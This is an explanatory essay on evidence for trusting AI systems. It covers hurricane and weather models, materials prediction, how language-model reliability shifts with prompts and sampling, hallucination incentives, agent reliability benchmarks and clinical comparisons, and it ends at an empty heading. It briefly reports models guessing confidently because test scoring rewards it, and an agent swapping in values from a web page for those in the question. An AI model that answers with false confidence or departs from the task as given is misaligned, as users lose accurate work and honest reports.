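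Google DeepMind's hurricane model first ran in real time in 2025. It learned from decades of past weather and storm records, and it forecasts days ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. In the National Hurricane Center's comparison, its track forecasts were slightly better than the official ones up to 72 hours ahead in the Atlantic, and better from 48 to 120 hours ahead in the eastern Pacific. Its Atlantic intensity forecasts were about as good as the official ones, though the official ones were better at 12 and 96 hours. The forecasters could see the model's output while making their own forecasts, which makes it more impressive that the model was sometimes more accurate.

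In August 2026 DeepMind published its own evaluation in Nature. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) summarises the finding that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model uses a grid of 28-by-28-kilometre cells. Meteorologists had thought that good intensity forecasts required a much finer grid, and DeepMind doesn't fully understand why its model works without one. Forecasters can rely on the model for ordinary storms without that explanation, because its record of errors is enough evidence. An explanation would be more useful for judging what the model might do with a storm unlike any before.

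By the next season the model's lead had grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, covers the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6. The model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model, and at five days it beat the official forecast by up to 30%. But on intensity it did only about as well as the official forecast, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

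These figures come mostly from the Pacific. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that only one Atlantic storm became a hurricane in 2026, compared with ten in the eastern Pacific. That storm was Isaias, in October, so Lowry's September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) counts Isaias as another big success for the model, but one storm adds little evidence. The center published its report on 2025 in March 2026, so its full assessment of 2026 probably won't appear until spring 2027.

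The people scoring the forecasts aren't entirely independent of DeepMind. Cangialosi and Martinez co-authored the Nature paper, as did James Franklin, the former Hurricane Center official who supplied Lowry's figures. This is less of a problem because the score doesn't depend on their opinion of the model. A track error is the distance between two positions on a map, and anyone with the forecasts and the best track can recalculate it. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* lists the error of every official forecast back to 1970.

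Average error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is from one run to the next, which forecasters care about. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors, but its forecasts jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. The center gives up some accuracy for this steadiness because officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it every six hours. A county emergency manager could reasonably prefer the slightly less accurate forecast.

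A model's good score on one quantity is little evidence that it will forecast another well. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose physics-based model many consider the best in the world, also runs an AI model. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 the AI model was excellent at forecasting hurricanes' tracks but had no skill at forecasting their intensity. It had learned from coarse data in which hurricanes look too weak, whereas DeepMind had added measured wind speeds to its training data. The fault was obvious within a season. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the fix the Centre had by August 2026, which cut the intensity error on the 2025 storms to about a third of what it had been. Because the correction was designed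 after that season, it should be expected to look good on those storms.

### Record-breaking weather

The most dangerous weather is often the least like the training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested how well AI models forecast such weather. They took the highest and lowest values for each place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period most of the models were trained on, and looked for later weather outside that range. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

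Most of the AI models beat HRES, the European Centre's main physics-based forecast, over all weather, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. It was as if their predictions were loosely capped near the most extreme value in their training data. They also tended to fail on the same cases as one another, like the language models described earlier.

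Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast, and their developers trained them to minimise squared error. The forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance of 34°C tomorrow and a 30% chance of 40°C, and the record is 38°C. The best single forecast by squared error is 0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 40 = 35.8°C, so a model with exactly the right odds would still not predict a record. HRES is one simulation of how the weather might develop, so it can forecast 40°C.

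This explains why the AI models predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors. On a day that reaches 40°C, the averaging model is wrong by 4.2 degrees. A simulation that predicts 40°C three times in ten, whatever the actual weather, is wrong by 6 degrees the other seven times, so its root mean square error is 5.0 degrees. To do better than the averaging model on record days, HRES must have had another advantage, such as its finer grid.

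Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They tested two AI ensembles, including DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Weather services usually correct the raw physics-based output before issuing a forecast. A standard correction reduced the share of missed records to about WeatherNext 2's level, but the corrected ensemble's Brier score was still worse.

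The result depends on which data are used to identify records. Weather centres combine millions of observations into a complete map of the atmosphere, and two such maps from the European Centre showed different records. One contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles did much better when checked against the map that resembled their training data, but the physics-based ensemble was better at predicting records for some times of day when checked against the other map. To settle the matter, Wessel and colleagues used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, and on these WeatherNext 2 was ahead by 10% for forecasts three days ahead and by 19% for forecasts three and a half days ahead.

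This is the better evidence on heat because of the station data. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records, since those models learn from the same history. For heat in 2022, that trouble did not make them worse than the physics-based ensemble. But Wessel and colleagues tested only one variable in one year, not cold, wind, heavy rain or hurricanes. A service that issues storm warnings still has good reason to run both kinds of model. It would need the physics-based system anyway, because the AI models learned from that system's data and start each forecast from its estimate of the current state of the atmosphere.

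### Conditions for earned trust

Both fields have good evidence because of conditions that many other fields lack. One is frequent feedback, which matters because a short record is compatible with very different error rates. If a model is right in 18 of 20 independent tests, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If it is right in 1,800 of 2,000, the range narrows to between 89% and 91%. Hurricane forecasts accumulate quickly, but the 240 that the center issued for the Atlantic in 2025 covered only 13 storms. Forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong together, so these 240 provide much less evidence than 240 independent tests would.

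The score should also leave little room for argument. In practice, this means setting the scoring rules before seeing the results and getting the answers from someone other than the developer. CASP and the Hurricane Center both do this well. The dispute about heat records shows that even a physical measurement becomes debatable when the event is rare and local.

A specialist model's track record is evidence of its reliability only on the kinds of cases it was tested on. AlphaFold's success with single protein domains doesn't extend to the effects of mutations, and years of accurate forecasts of ordinary weather are little evidence that a model can forecast unprecedented weather. The models' confidence scores have the same limit because they are also based on past cases.

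Comparing a model with an established method also helps. The center needed its simple baseline to tell whether a model was good or the season was just easy to forecast, and it needed the official forecast to tell whether a skilful model added anything to what forecasters already had.

| | Hurricane tracks | Protein structures | New materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an answer | Hours to days | Months, with a contest every two years | Often months or years, and for few candidates |
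| What the model's output is scored against | The storm's position | Measured positions of atoms | Usually another calculation |
| Familiar cases | Ordinary storms | Single domains | Compounds similar to known ones |
| Method to compare with | Official forecasts and a simple baseline | Rival teams and laboratory structures | Physics calculations and chemists' judgement |

### Predicted materials, where answers are slow

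*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind model for finding new crystals. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms couldn't lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other known compounds. GNoME estimates the energy, and the researchers check promising candidates with a slower physics calculation. They found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known compounds. About 381,000 of these remained stable when also compared with one another. More than 80% of the model's later suggestions passed the physics check.

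That figure measures agreement with a calculation rather than with experiment. The calculation treats the crystal as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero, and doesn't show whether anyone can make it. Merchant and colleagues found that other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures, which is evidence that the method can find real materials. But chemists chose those 736 for their own reasons, and those structures are probably easier to make than most, so nobody can work out a success rate for the other 380,000.

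Selecting candidates by a model's predictions makes errors more likely among those selected. When a model ranks millions of crystals and researchers keep those with the lowest predicted energy, they keep the stable ones along with those whose energy the model underestimated. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with a small average error can still produce many false positives, because many candidates lie close to the line between stable and unstable.

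Making a predicted material doesn't always settle whether the prediction was right, because experts can disagree about what was made. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempts in 17 days. Software identified most of the products from their X-ray patterns. Leeman, Liu and colleagues checked the patterns by hand and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which two metals share the same sites at random, whereas the predictions gave each metal its own sites. The two versions can have very similar X-ray patterns.

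None of this shows that GNoME's predictions are bad. Chemists can still use them as a list of candidates to test, as the archaeologists in Nazca used theirs, although a failed synthesis takes weeks, much longer than looking at a photograph. To measure the success rate, laboratories would have to try to make a random sample of the predicted materials, publish the failures and have independent crystallographers identify the products. Even then, a failed attempt might mean only that the chemists had used the wrong recipe.

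## Why a language model's reliability varies with the task and the prompt

A hurricane model has a meaningful average error because it forecasts the same things every time, such as the position of a storm. A language model has no fixed task, so its accuracy depends on what people ask it to do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. The same model does much worse on the tests of professional work in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* and *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*.

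| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Research calculations in physics | 98% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Long professional workflows | 42.6% |
| Senior SWE-bench | Senior-level software engineering | 36.8% |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% |

Chandra and colleagues kept problems that agents could solve, whereas Snorkel AI collects tests that the best models still fail, so the table doesn't show that physics is easier for Astra than accounting. Even so, an accountant couldn't predict from the 98% alone how well Astra would do at accounting.

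### How one request can get different answers

Epic's sepsis score takes a chart in a fixed format and returns one number. A chatbot accepts any text, so its accuracy is an average over whatever questions a tester chose:

Overall accuracy = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

A model's overall accuracy is Σ wᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is its accuracy on questions of type i and wᵢ is the share of questions of that type. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions about drug interactions and 60% of dose calculations. On a ward where staff ask four drug-interaction questions for every dose calculation, it is 88% accurate. On a ward where the proportions are reversed, it is 67% accurate.

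Language models also give open-ended answers, which are harder to grade. A three-paragraph answer may give the right diagnosis and the wrong dose, and the grader has to decide whether that counts as correct. The best model can also depend on what the user needs. When Testoni and Calixto compared older models on questions about children's medicine, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right more often than Llama-3.1-70B (89% against 85%), but Llama's confidence matched its accuracy better, so a clinic that sends doubtful answers to a doctor might reasonably prefer Llama.

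Random sampling adds variation even when the question stays the same. If the model gives each possible next token a probability pᵢ, a temperature of T changes it to:

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only when the most likely token is the right one. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 5, and a model gives "5" a probability of 70% and "50" a probability of 30%. At a temperature of 1, it writes the wrong dose three times in ten. At 0.5, the probability of "5" rises to 84%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. If "50" had been more likely, a low temperature would have produced the wrong dose nearly every time.

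A temperature of zero doesn't remove all the variation. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result slightly. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. Everything it writes afterwards builds on that token, so two answers to the same prompt can differ greatly.

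A language model's reliability also depends on how a request is worded. Rabanser and colleagues give the invented example of an AI travel agent that can handle a request to leave on "Friday morning" but books the wrong date when a customer writes "Friday AM". In their experiment, described below, rewording did reduce accuracy.

A language model's reliability also depends on what other material it has been given. The hospital assistant built on Qwen3 works from passages that a search step fetches from the patient's record, so it can leave out an allergy because the search missed the page that lists it. More material doesn't always help. Chandra and colleagues ran every agent once with web access and once without. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper online and used the paper's starting values instead of those in the question. It did not make that mistake without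 web access.

Finally, a company can replace the model behind a chatbot, its standing instructions or its search tool without changing the name that users see. Software developers can often ask for a fixed version of a model, but people who use the chatbot directly usually can't. A hospital that tested its chatbot in March may therefore be using a different system in June. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, which would also catch failures caused by changes in the documents and databases around the model.

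### Why language models make up answers

The errors that worry people most are what researchers call hallucinations, which are fluent, specific and false, such as an invented legal case. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

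Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They ask how well anyone could sort plausible statements into true and false, given a half-and-half mixture of the two. A language model can do this sorting, because a statement can count as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. So if the model gave high probability to true statements and almost none to false ones, it would also be a good sorter. Where good sorting is impossible, the model must sometimes produce false statements. The result, in simplified form, is:

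share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (a small correction) − δ

The correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. If the sorting error rate is 10% and the other terms are negligible, at least 20% of the generated statements will be false.

A model can learn to recognise correct spellings it has seldom seen because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues apply Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have appeared exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained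 should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the training text is true.

Fabrication is still avoidable. A program could answer questions from a list of answers and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never make anything up. It would be badly calibrated by the formula's definition, because it would say "I don't know" far more often than the writers of its training text did. The theorem applies to models that match their training text closely, and the second round of training can move a model away from that text.

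Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models for the fabrication that remains. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is:

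p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so it pays to answer only when confidence exceeds the target.

For example, suppose two models can each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. On the other 40, the cautious model says "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 4 right. Ordinary scoring puts the guesser ahead by 64 to 60. With a target of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points, and the cautious model wins by 60 to −44.

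OpenAI, where Kalai works, published a real example alongside the paper in September 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions and answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. An accuracy ranking would put o4-mini first, though it gave nearly three times as many false answers. The figures show that developers can greatly reduce fabrication with little loss of accuracy, but they don't measure how often a current chatbot makes things up in ordinary use, because these models are now old and the questions were chosen to be difficult.

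Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives is plausible, but they support it with reasoning rather than an experiment. Nobody has shown that changing the popular tests would change how companies train their models. A company whose customers complain about invented references also has a reason to fix the problem, regardless of how the tests are scored.

Language models fabricate most often on subjects where users are least able to notice. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies that found more fabrication on subjects that are rare in the training text. It also tests models on concepts that don't exist, for which any confident description must be false, and finds that the models behave much as they do with rare real concepts. A model is more likely to invent details about an obscure syndrome than about diabetes, and a doctor is less likely to recognise them as false.

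### Repeated runs and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested how much these kinds of variation matter for agents. They ran 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tasks from two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, reading files and combining the information in them. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customers who want refunds or changes to bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

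Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then had another model reword each request five ways, renamed fields and changed date formats in the tools, and made the tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each agent finished, they also asked it how confident it was.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, gives the scores. On every measure below except accuracy, 1 is the best possible score.

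| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Agent with the highest reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome on each run | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| AUROC of its confidence | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy. The gap looks larger in the raw scores than it is, because the least reliable agent already scored 0.69 and reliability had less room to improve. Between the least and most accurate agents, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by about three-quarters for accuracy and by about half for reliability.

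The small change in consistency can also mislead, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent. Outcomes can vary most when an agent succeeds on about half of its attempts, a stage agents pass through as they improve. The least consistent agent on the dashboard had a consistency score of 0.55 and was 50.3% accurate. Consistency can therefore fall and then recover between very weak agents and strong ones, even if the overall trend is flat.

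The AUROC, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, is more worrying. It was barely above chance for the most accurate agent and slightly higher for the least accurate one. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their average confidence is closer to their average accuracy, but that does little to help someone decide which of today's ten refunds to check.

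Most agents recovered from simulated tool failures with little or no loss of accuracy, but agents lost between 4% and 24% of their accuracy when requests were reworded. Some of that loss may come from rewordings that accidentally dropped a detail. Rewording reduced accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few possible actions, so it often takes the same action even if it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start an entirely different web search.

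The dashboard's latest update added models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The update also corrected the consistency formula, which had wrongly given a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so figures from the original preprint understate agents' consistency. These results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. Two benchmarks, one of them very small, are too little evidence to assume that the same pattern holds for these newer models.

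### How errors add up over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If each of n steps independently succeeds with probability p and the agent never recovers from a mistake, the chance of finishing correctly is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds 60.5% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete 50 steps correctly in 99% of attempts, the agent would need a success rate of 99.98% per step.

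GLM 5.3 made this kind of mistake in the physics test. It made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, which is largely why it did worse with web access than without. Scores on Agents' Last Exam show a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra earned 73.1% of the available credit but passed only 42.6% of the tasks, so it probably got many tasks mostly right without passing them.

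Raising an agent's average success rate per step to the power of the number of steps underestimates how many tasks it will finish correctly when the tasks vary in difficulty. For an agent that averages 99% per step, this formula predicts that it will finish 61% of its 50-step tasks correctly. If half of the tasks have steps that never fail and the other half have steps that succeed 98% of the time, the average is still 99%, but the agent finishes 68% of the tasks correctly because the errors are concentrated in the hard ones.

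Checking makes a bigger difference. Suppose that each step has an error rate e, and that a check catches a share d of the errors without rejecting any correct work. The agent redoes whatever the check rejects, with the same chance of error as before. The chance that a step ends up wrong is then:

e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

With e at 1%, the results for a 50-step task are:

| Share of errors caught | Tasks finished correctly |
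|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 99% | 99.5% |

A mediocre check that runs after every step can help more than a considerably better model. In a conference talk, Kirgis (2025), who also worked on the Princeton study, reported that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. This may be partly because tasks with checkable answers are easier in other ways.

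The table assumes that a second attempt can succeed where the first one failed. Suppose instead that the check catches 90% of errors, but the agent would repeat half of all errors on every attempt, so it stops and asks for help when the check catches one of these. It then finishes about 76% of tasks correctly, stops on 20% and delivers a wrong result without warning on 4%. Without the check, it would have delivered a wrong result without warning on 40%. The check mainly turns hidden failures into visible ones, which helps a lot if somebody is available to deal with them.

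InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six checking methods. Having the model vote on its answers or correct its own work did not recover accuracy and only held back doubtful records. Fixed rules worked better than more model calls. This makes sense, because a rule that an invoice's lines must add up to its total can catch a misreading that the model might repeat.

A check, like a rerun of the task, helps only if it happens before the action takes effect. The airline agents' most common rule violation was making wrong charges and refunds, which can be hard to reverse.

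### Well-defined problems and open-ended work

On some tasks, language models are now more dependable than most experts. TheoPhysEval has 50 problems from active researchers in fields from fluid flow to black holes, and nobody had published the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. Astra solved 49 of them without human help, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the three other agents solved between 21 and 34. Each agent attempted each problem only once, so Astra's score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%.

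Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of Astra's answers as wrong. They then consulted the people who had set those problems and found that each had made a subtle error. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions. Astra is unlikely to have matched a wrong reference answer by chance, because most of the answers were numbers that are hard to guess.

These problems required skill but no new ideas. Most took a published calculation and changed its conditions. In one case, the original calculation was in five dimensions and the problem was in four. Adapting it took one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Astra missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. The problem was worded slightly loosely, but Chandra and colleagues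 included it because researchers often have to work from imprecise data.

Models scored lower on *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) than on TheoPhysEval. The five models tested solved 49% to 68% of the problems that required deriving a published result and, without tools, 19% to 74% of those that required working out what follows when the theory's assumptions change. Part of the difference may come from the marking, because PHYRD grades the parts of a solution as well as its conclusion. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the best models got over 95% of 75 problems right, but that models sometimes reached a correct answer by reasoning that did not support it. This could mislead a physicist who plans to reuse the derivation, though not one who needs only the number.

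Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, they asked agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". They finished those tests by July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra existed. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the Princeton reliability study, so the two findings are not fully independent.

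Chandra and colleagues have the same impression of agents' work in physics, though they stress that they can't quantify it. In their experience, agents are bad at dropping a problem that has become too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. Training may partly explain the gap, since developers can automatically reward a model for a correct calculation but not for choosing a good question.

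Verifiability explains only part of the variation in reliability. The tasks in Agents' Last Exam have checkable outcomes, yet the leading model there, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed only 45.9% of them. A task's length and number of separate requirements also seem to matter. A user therefore has more reason to trust a model with a short, precisely stated calculation than with a long project, even one that produces a checkable spreadsheet.

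### The effect of the person asking

All of these tests gave the model a complete question, which people often don't do. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) wrote ten medical scenarios and asked 1,298 people what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants had help from one of three language models, and the others used whatever source they liked, such as a search engine.

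Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without a model. Both users and models made mistakes in the conversations. Users left out important symptoms, and they didn't always include the right condition in their answer even when the model had named it.

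The three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now well out of date. A newer model might ask for the missing symptoms. The participants may also have been less careful because they were acting out a scenario rather than describing their own pain. But better medical knowledge in the models would have done little to close the gap in naming conditions, because they already named a relevant one nearly every time when given the full scenario.

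A skilled user can instead make a model more accurate. Chandra and colleagues expect that physicists who examined an agent's work and asked for corrections could substantially raise the accuracy of even the weakest agents in their test. They didn't try this, but a physicist would probably notice a five-dimensional formula in a four-dimensional problem. A patient who has never heard of a condition has no similar way to notice that the chatbot has missed it.

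## Direct comparisons of language models and specialist models

A hospital can't tell from separate track records whether a sepsis score or a chatbot would monitor its patients better, because researchers usually test the two kinds of system on different cases. The most useful evidence comes from studies in which both do the same task on the same data.

### The argument for narrow networks

*In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues that narrow neural networks deserve more trust than LLMs. Chip makers find out how fast a chip can run before errors appear and warn customers not to exceed that speed, but nobody has found a similar safe operating range for LLMs. An LLM also feeds each word it writes back into its input, so an early error can grow. A network that only turns inputs into outputs has no such loop. According to the column, a theorem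 guarantees that such a network's error stays within a limit if the network is large enough and has enough data. The quantity the network models must also be bounded and continuous, meaning that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output.

In its standard form, the theorem establishes only that some network comes close to the right function, not that training will find that network. The conditions also exclude much of narrow AI. The column itself calls image-labelling networks fragile, because changing a few pixels can change the answer, and that description fits many classifiers. It also says that neural weather forecasts become unreliable after a few days, but DeepMind's hurricane model has beaten the official track forecasts at five days.

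The conclusion could still be right even though the proof is weak. If so, a narrow network should usually outperform an LLM on the same task.

### Predicting death and sepsis from patient records

In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on intensive care records, which contain blood tests, heart rates and other measurements taken at irregular times. Four of the five datasets were for predicting death in hospital, and the fifth, P19, was for predicting sepsis within six hours. One of the specialist models was GRU-D, a 2018 neural network that reads measurements in order and allows for missing values.

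Their main score was average precision. Suppose a model ranks patients from highest to lowest risk, and a nurse works down the list. Then:

Average precision = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here Rₙ is the share of all true cases that appear among the first n patients, and Pₙ is the share of those n patients who are true cases. If there are two true cases and the model ranks them first and third, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 83%. A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, so a high score is harder to reach when a condition is rare.

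| | Death in hospital (P12) | Sepsis within six hours (P19) |
|---|---|---|
| GRU-D | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.1, not trained for the task | 49.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, not trained for the task | 26.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B after TRIAGE training | 59.0 | 53.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 7.0 points below GRU-D at predicting deaths and 47.3 points below it at predicting sepsis. It ranked patients by sepsis risk better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.72 against GRU-D's 0.90. But because sepsis was rare, a moderately good ranking still put many patients without sepsis ahead of those who had it. The researchers tried GPT-5.1 on only these two datasets because the licences for the other three forbid sending patient data to outside companies.

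Asking a language model to reason before it answers can make its risk scores worse. Jang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, predict deaths among 3,228 patients. When it answered straight away, its confidence ranged from 50% to 100%. When it reasoned first, its confidence never fell below 99.98%, too narrow a range to help a nurse decide which of two patients to see first. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the model's answer matched it.

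TRIAGE is a training method meant to prevent this. A larger model writes the evidence for survival and the evidence for death separately, and a small model learns to produce both. The small model then answers without first stating a verdict, and the probability it gives to "death" is the risk score. In a second stage, Jang and colleagues rewarded it for giving higher scores to patients who died than to those who survived. They applied the method to Qwen3-4B, which is tiny by current standards.

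The trained model averaged 57.4 across the five datasets, compared with 55.5 for GRU-D. It beat the best specialist network on four of the datasets, all except the sepsis one, but its lead was less than a point on three of them. Its calibration error fell from 0.180 after the first stage of training to 0.038 after the second. The published calibration results cover only language models, so they don't show whether the trained model was better calibrated than GRU-D.

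A hospital that wants only a score would gain little by replacing GRU-D with this model. The new model's main advantage is its written evidence, which seems to be connected to the score. When the researchers erased the measurements cited in the explanations, the predictions changed much more than when they erased the same number of randomly chosen measurements.

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models with six conventional ones, such as logistic regression and random forests, on seven outcomes for intensive care patients in Boston. The conventional models ran on their default settings, so tuning might have improved them. Even so, they outperformed the language models with one exception. A Gemini Flash model scored 85.4% on average precision for predicting early admission to intensive care, against 84.7% for the best conventional model. About 70% of patients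 in that test were admitted early, so a random ranking would have scored about 70%.

The gap depended heavily on the outcome being predicted. For deaths in hospital, the best language model had an AUROC of 0.87 and the best conventional model 0.91. For readmission within 30 days, the figures were 0.52 and 0.73, and most of the language models ranked patients slightly worse than chance. This could be because medical textbooks describe the signs that a patient may die, whereas readmission may depend more on the hospital and on the patient's life outside it, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. The language models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

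### Estimating how long cancer patients will live

A newer language model came closer on a different task. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-Sol with random survival forests, which are random forests that predict the time until an event. The researchers turned the records of patients with one of five kinds of cancer into short written descriptions and asked GPT-5.6-Sol how long each patient would live. They trained a separate forest for each cancer in each of two groups of patients, while the language model received no training on either group.

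For lung cancer in one group, GPT-5.6-Sol's estimates were off by an average of 2.35 years and the forest's by 2.16. For prostate cancer in the same group, the language model had the smaller average error (5.52 years against 6.58). But the forest ranked patients by risk more accurately for every cancer in both groups. Even for prostate cancer, it ordered about 82% of patient pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the language model.

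One model can estimate survival times more accurately than another but rank patients less accurately. Suppose one patient lives for two years and another for four. A model that predicts 3.1 and 2.9 years is off by 1.1 years each time and gets the order wrong, while a model that predicts 0.5 and 2.5 years is off by 1.5 years each time but gets the order right. A model can make a fair estimate from how long people with a given cancer typically live, but to rank two people with the same cancer, it has to use the details that predict which of them will live longer.

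The first kind of knowledge matters to a patient who asks a chatbot "How long do I have?", and the second to a clinic deciding whom to treat first. The clinic should use the forest if it has one. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues think language models are most useful where nobody has the data to train a specialist model. Their calibration findings are hard to use because GPT-5.6-Sol fails the test for every cancer in both groups according to the paper's results section, but passes for two of them according to its discussion.

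### Sorting text and reading images

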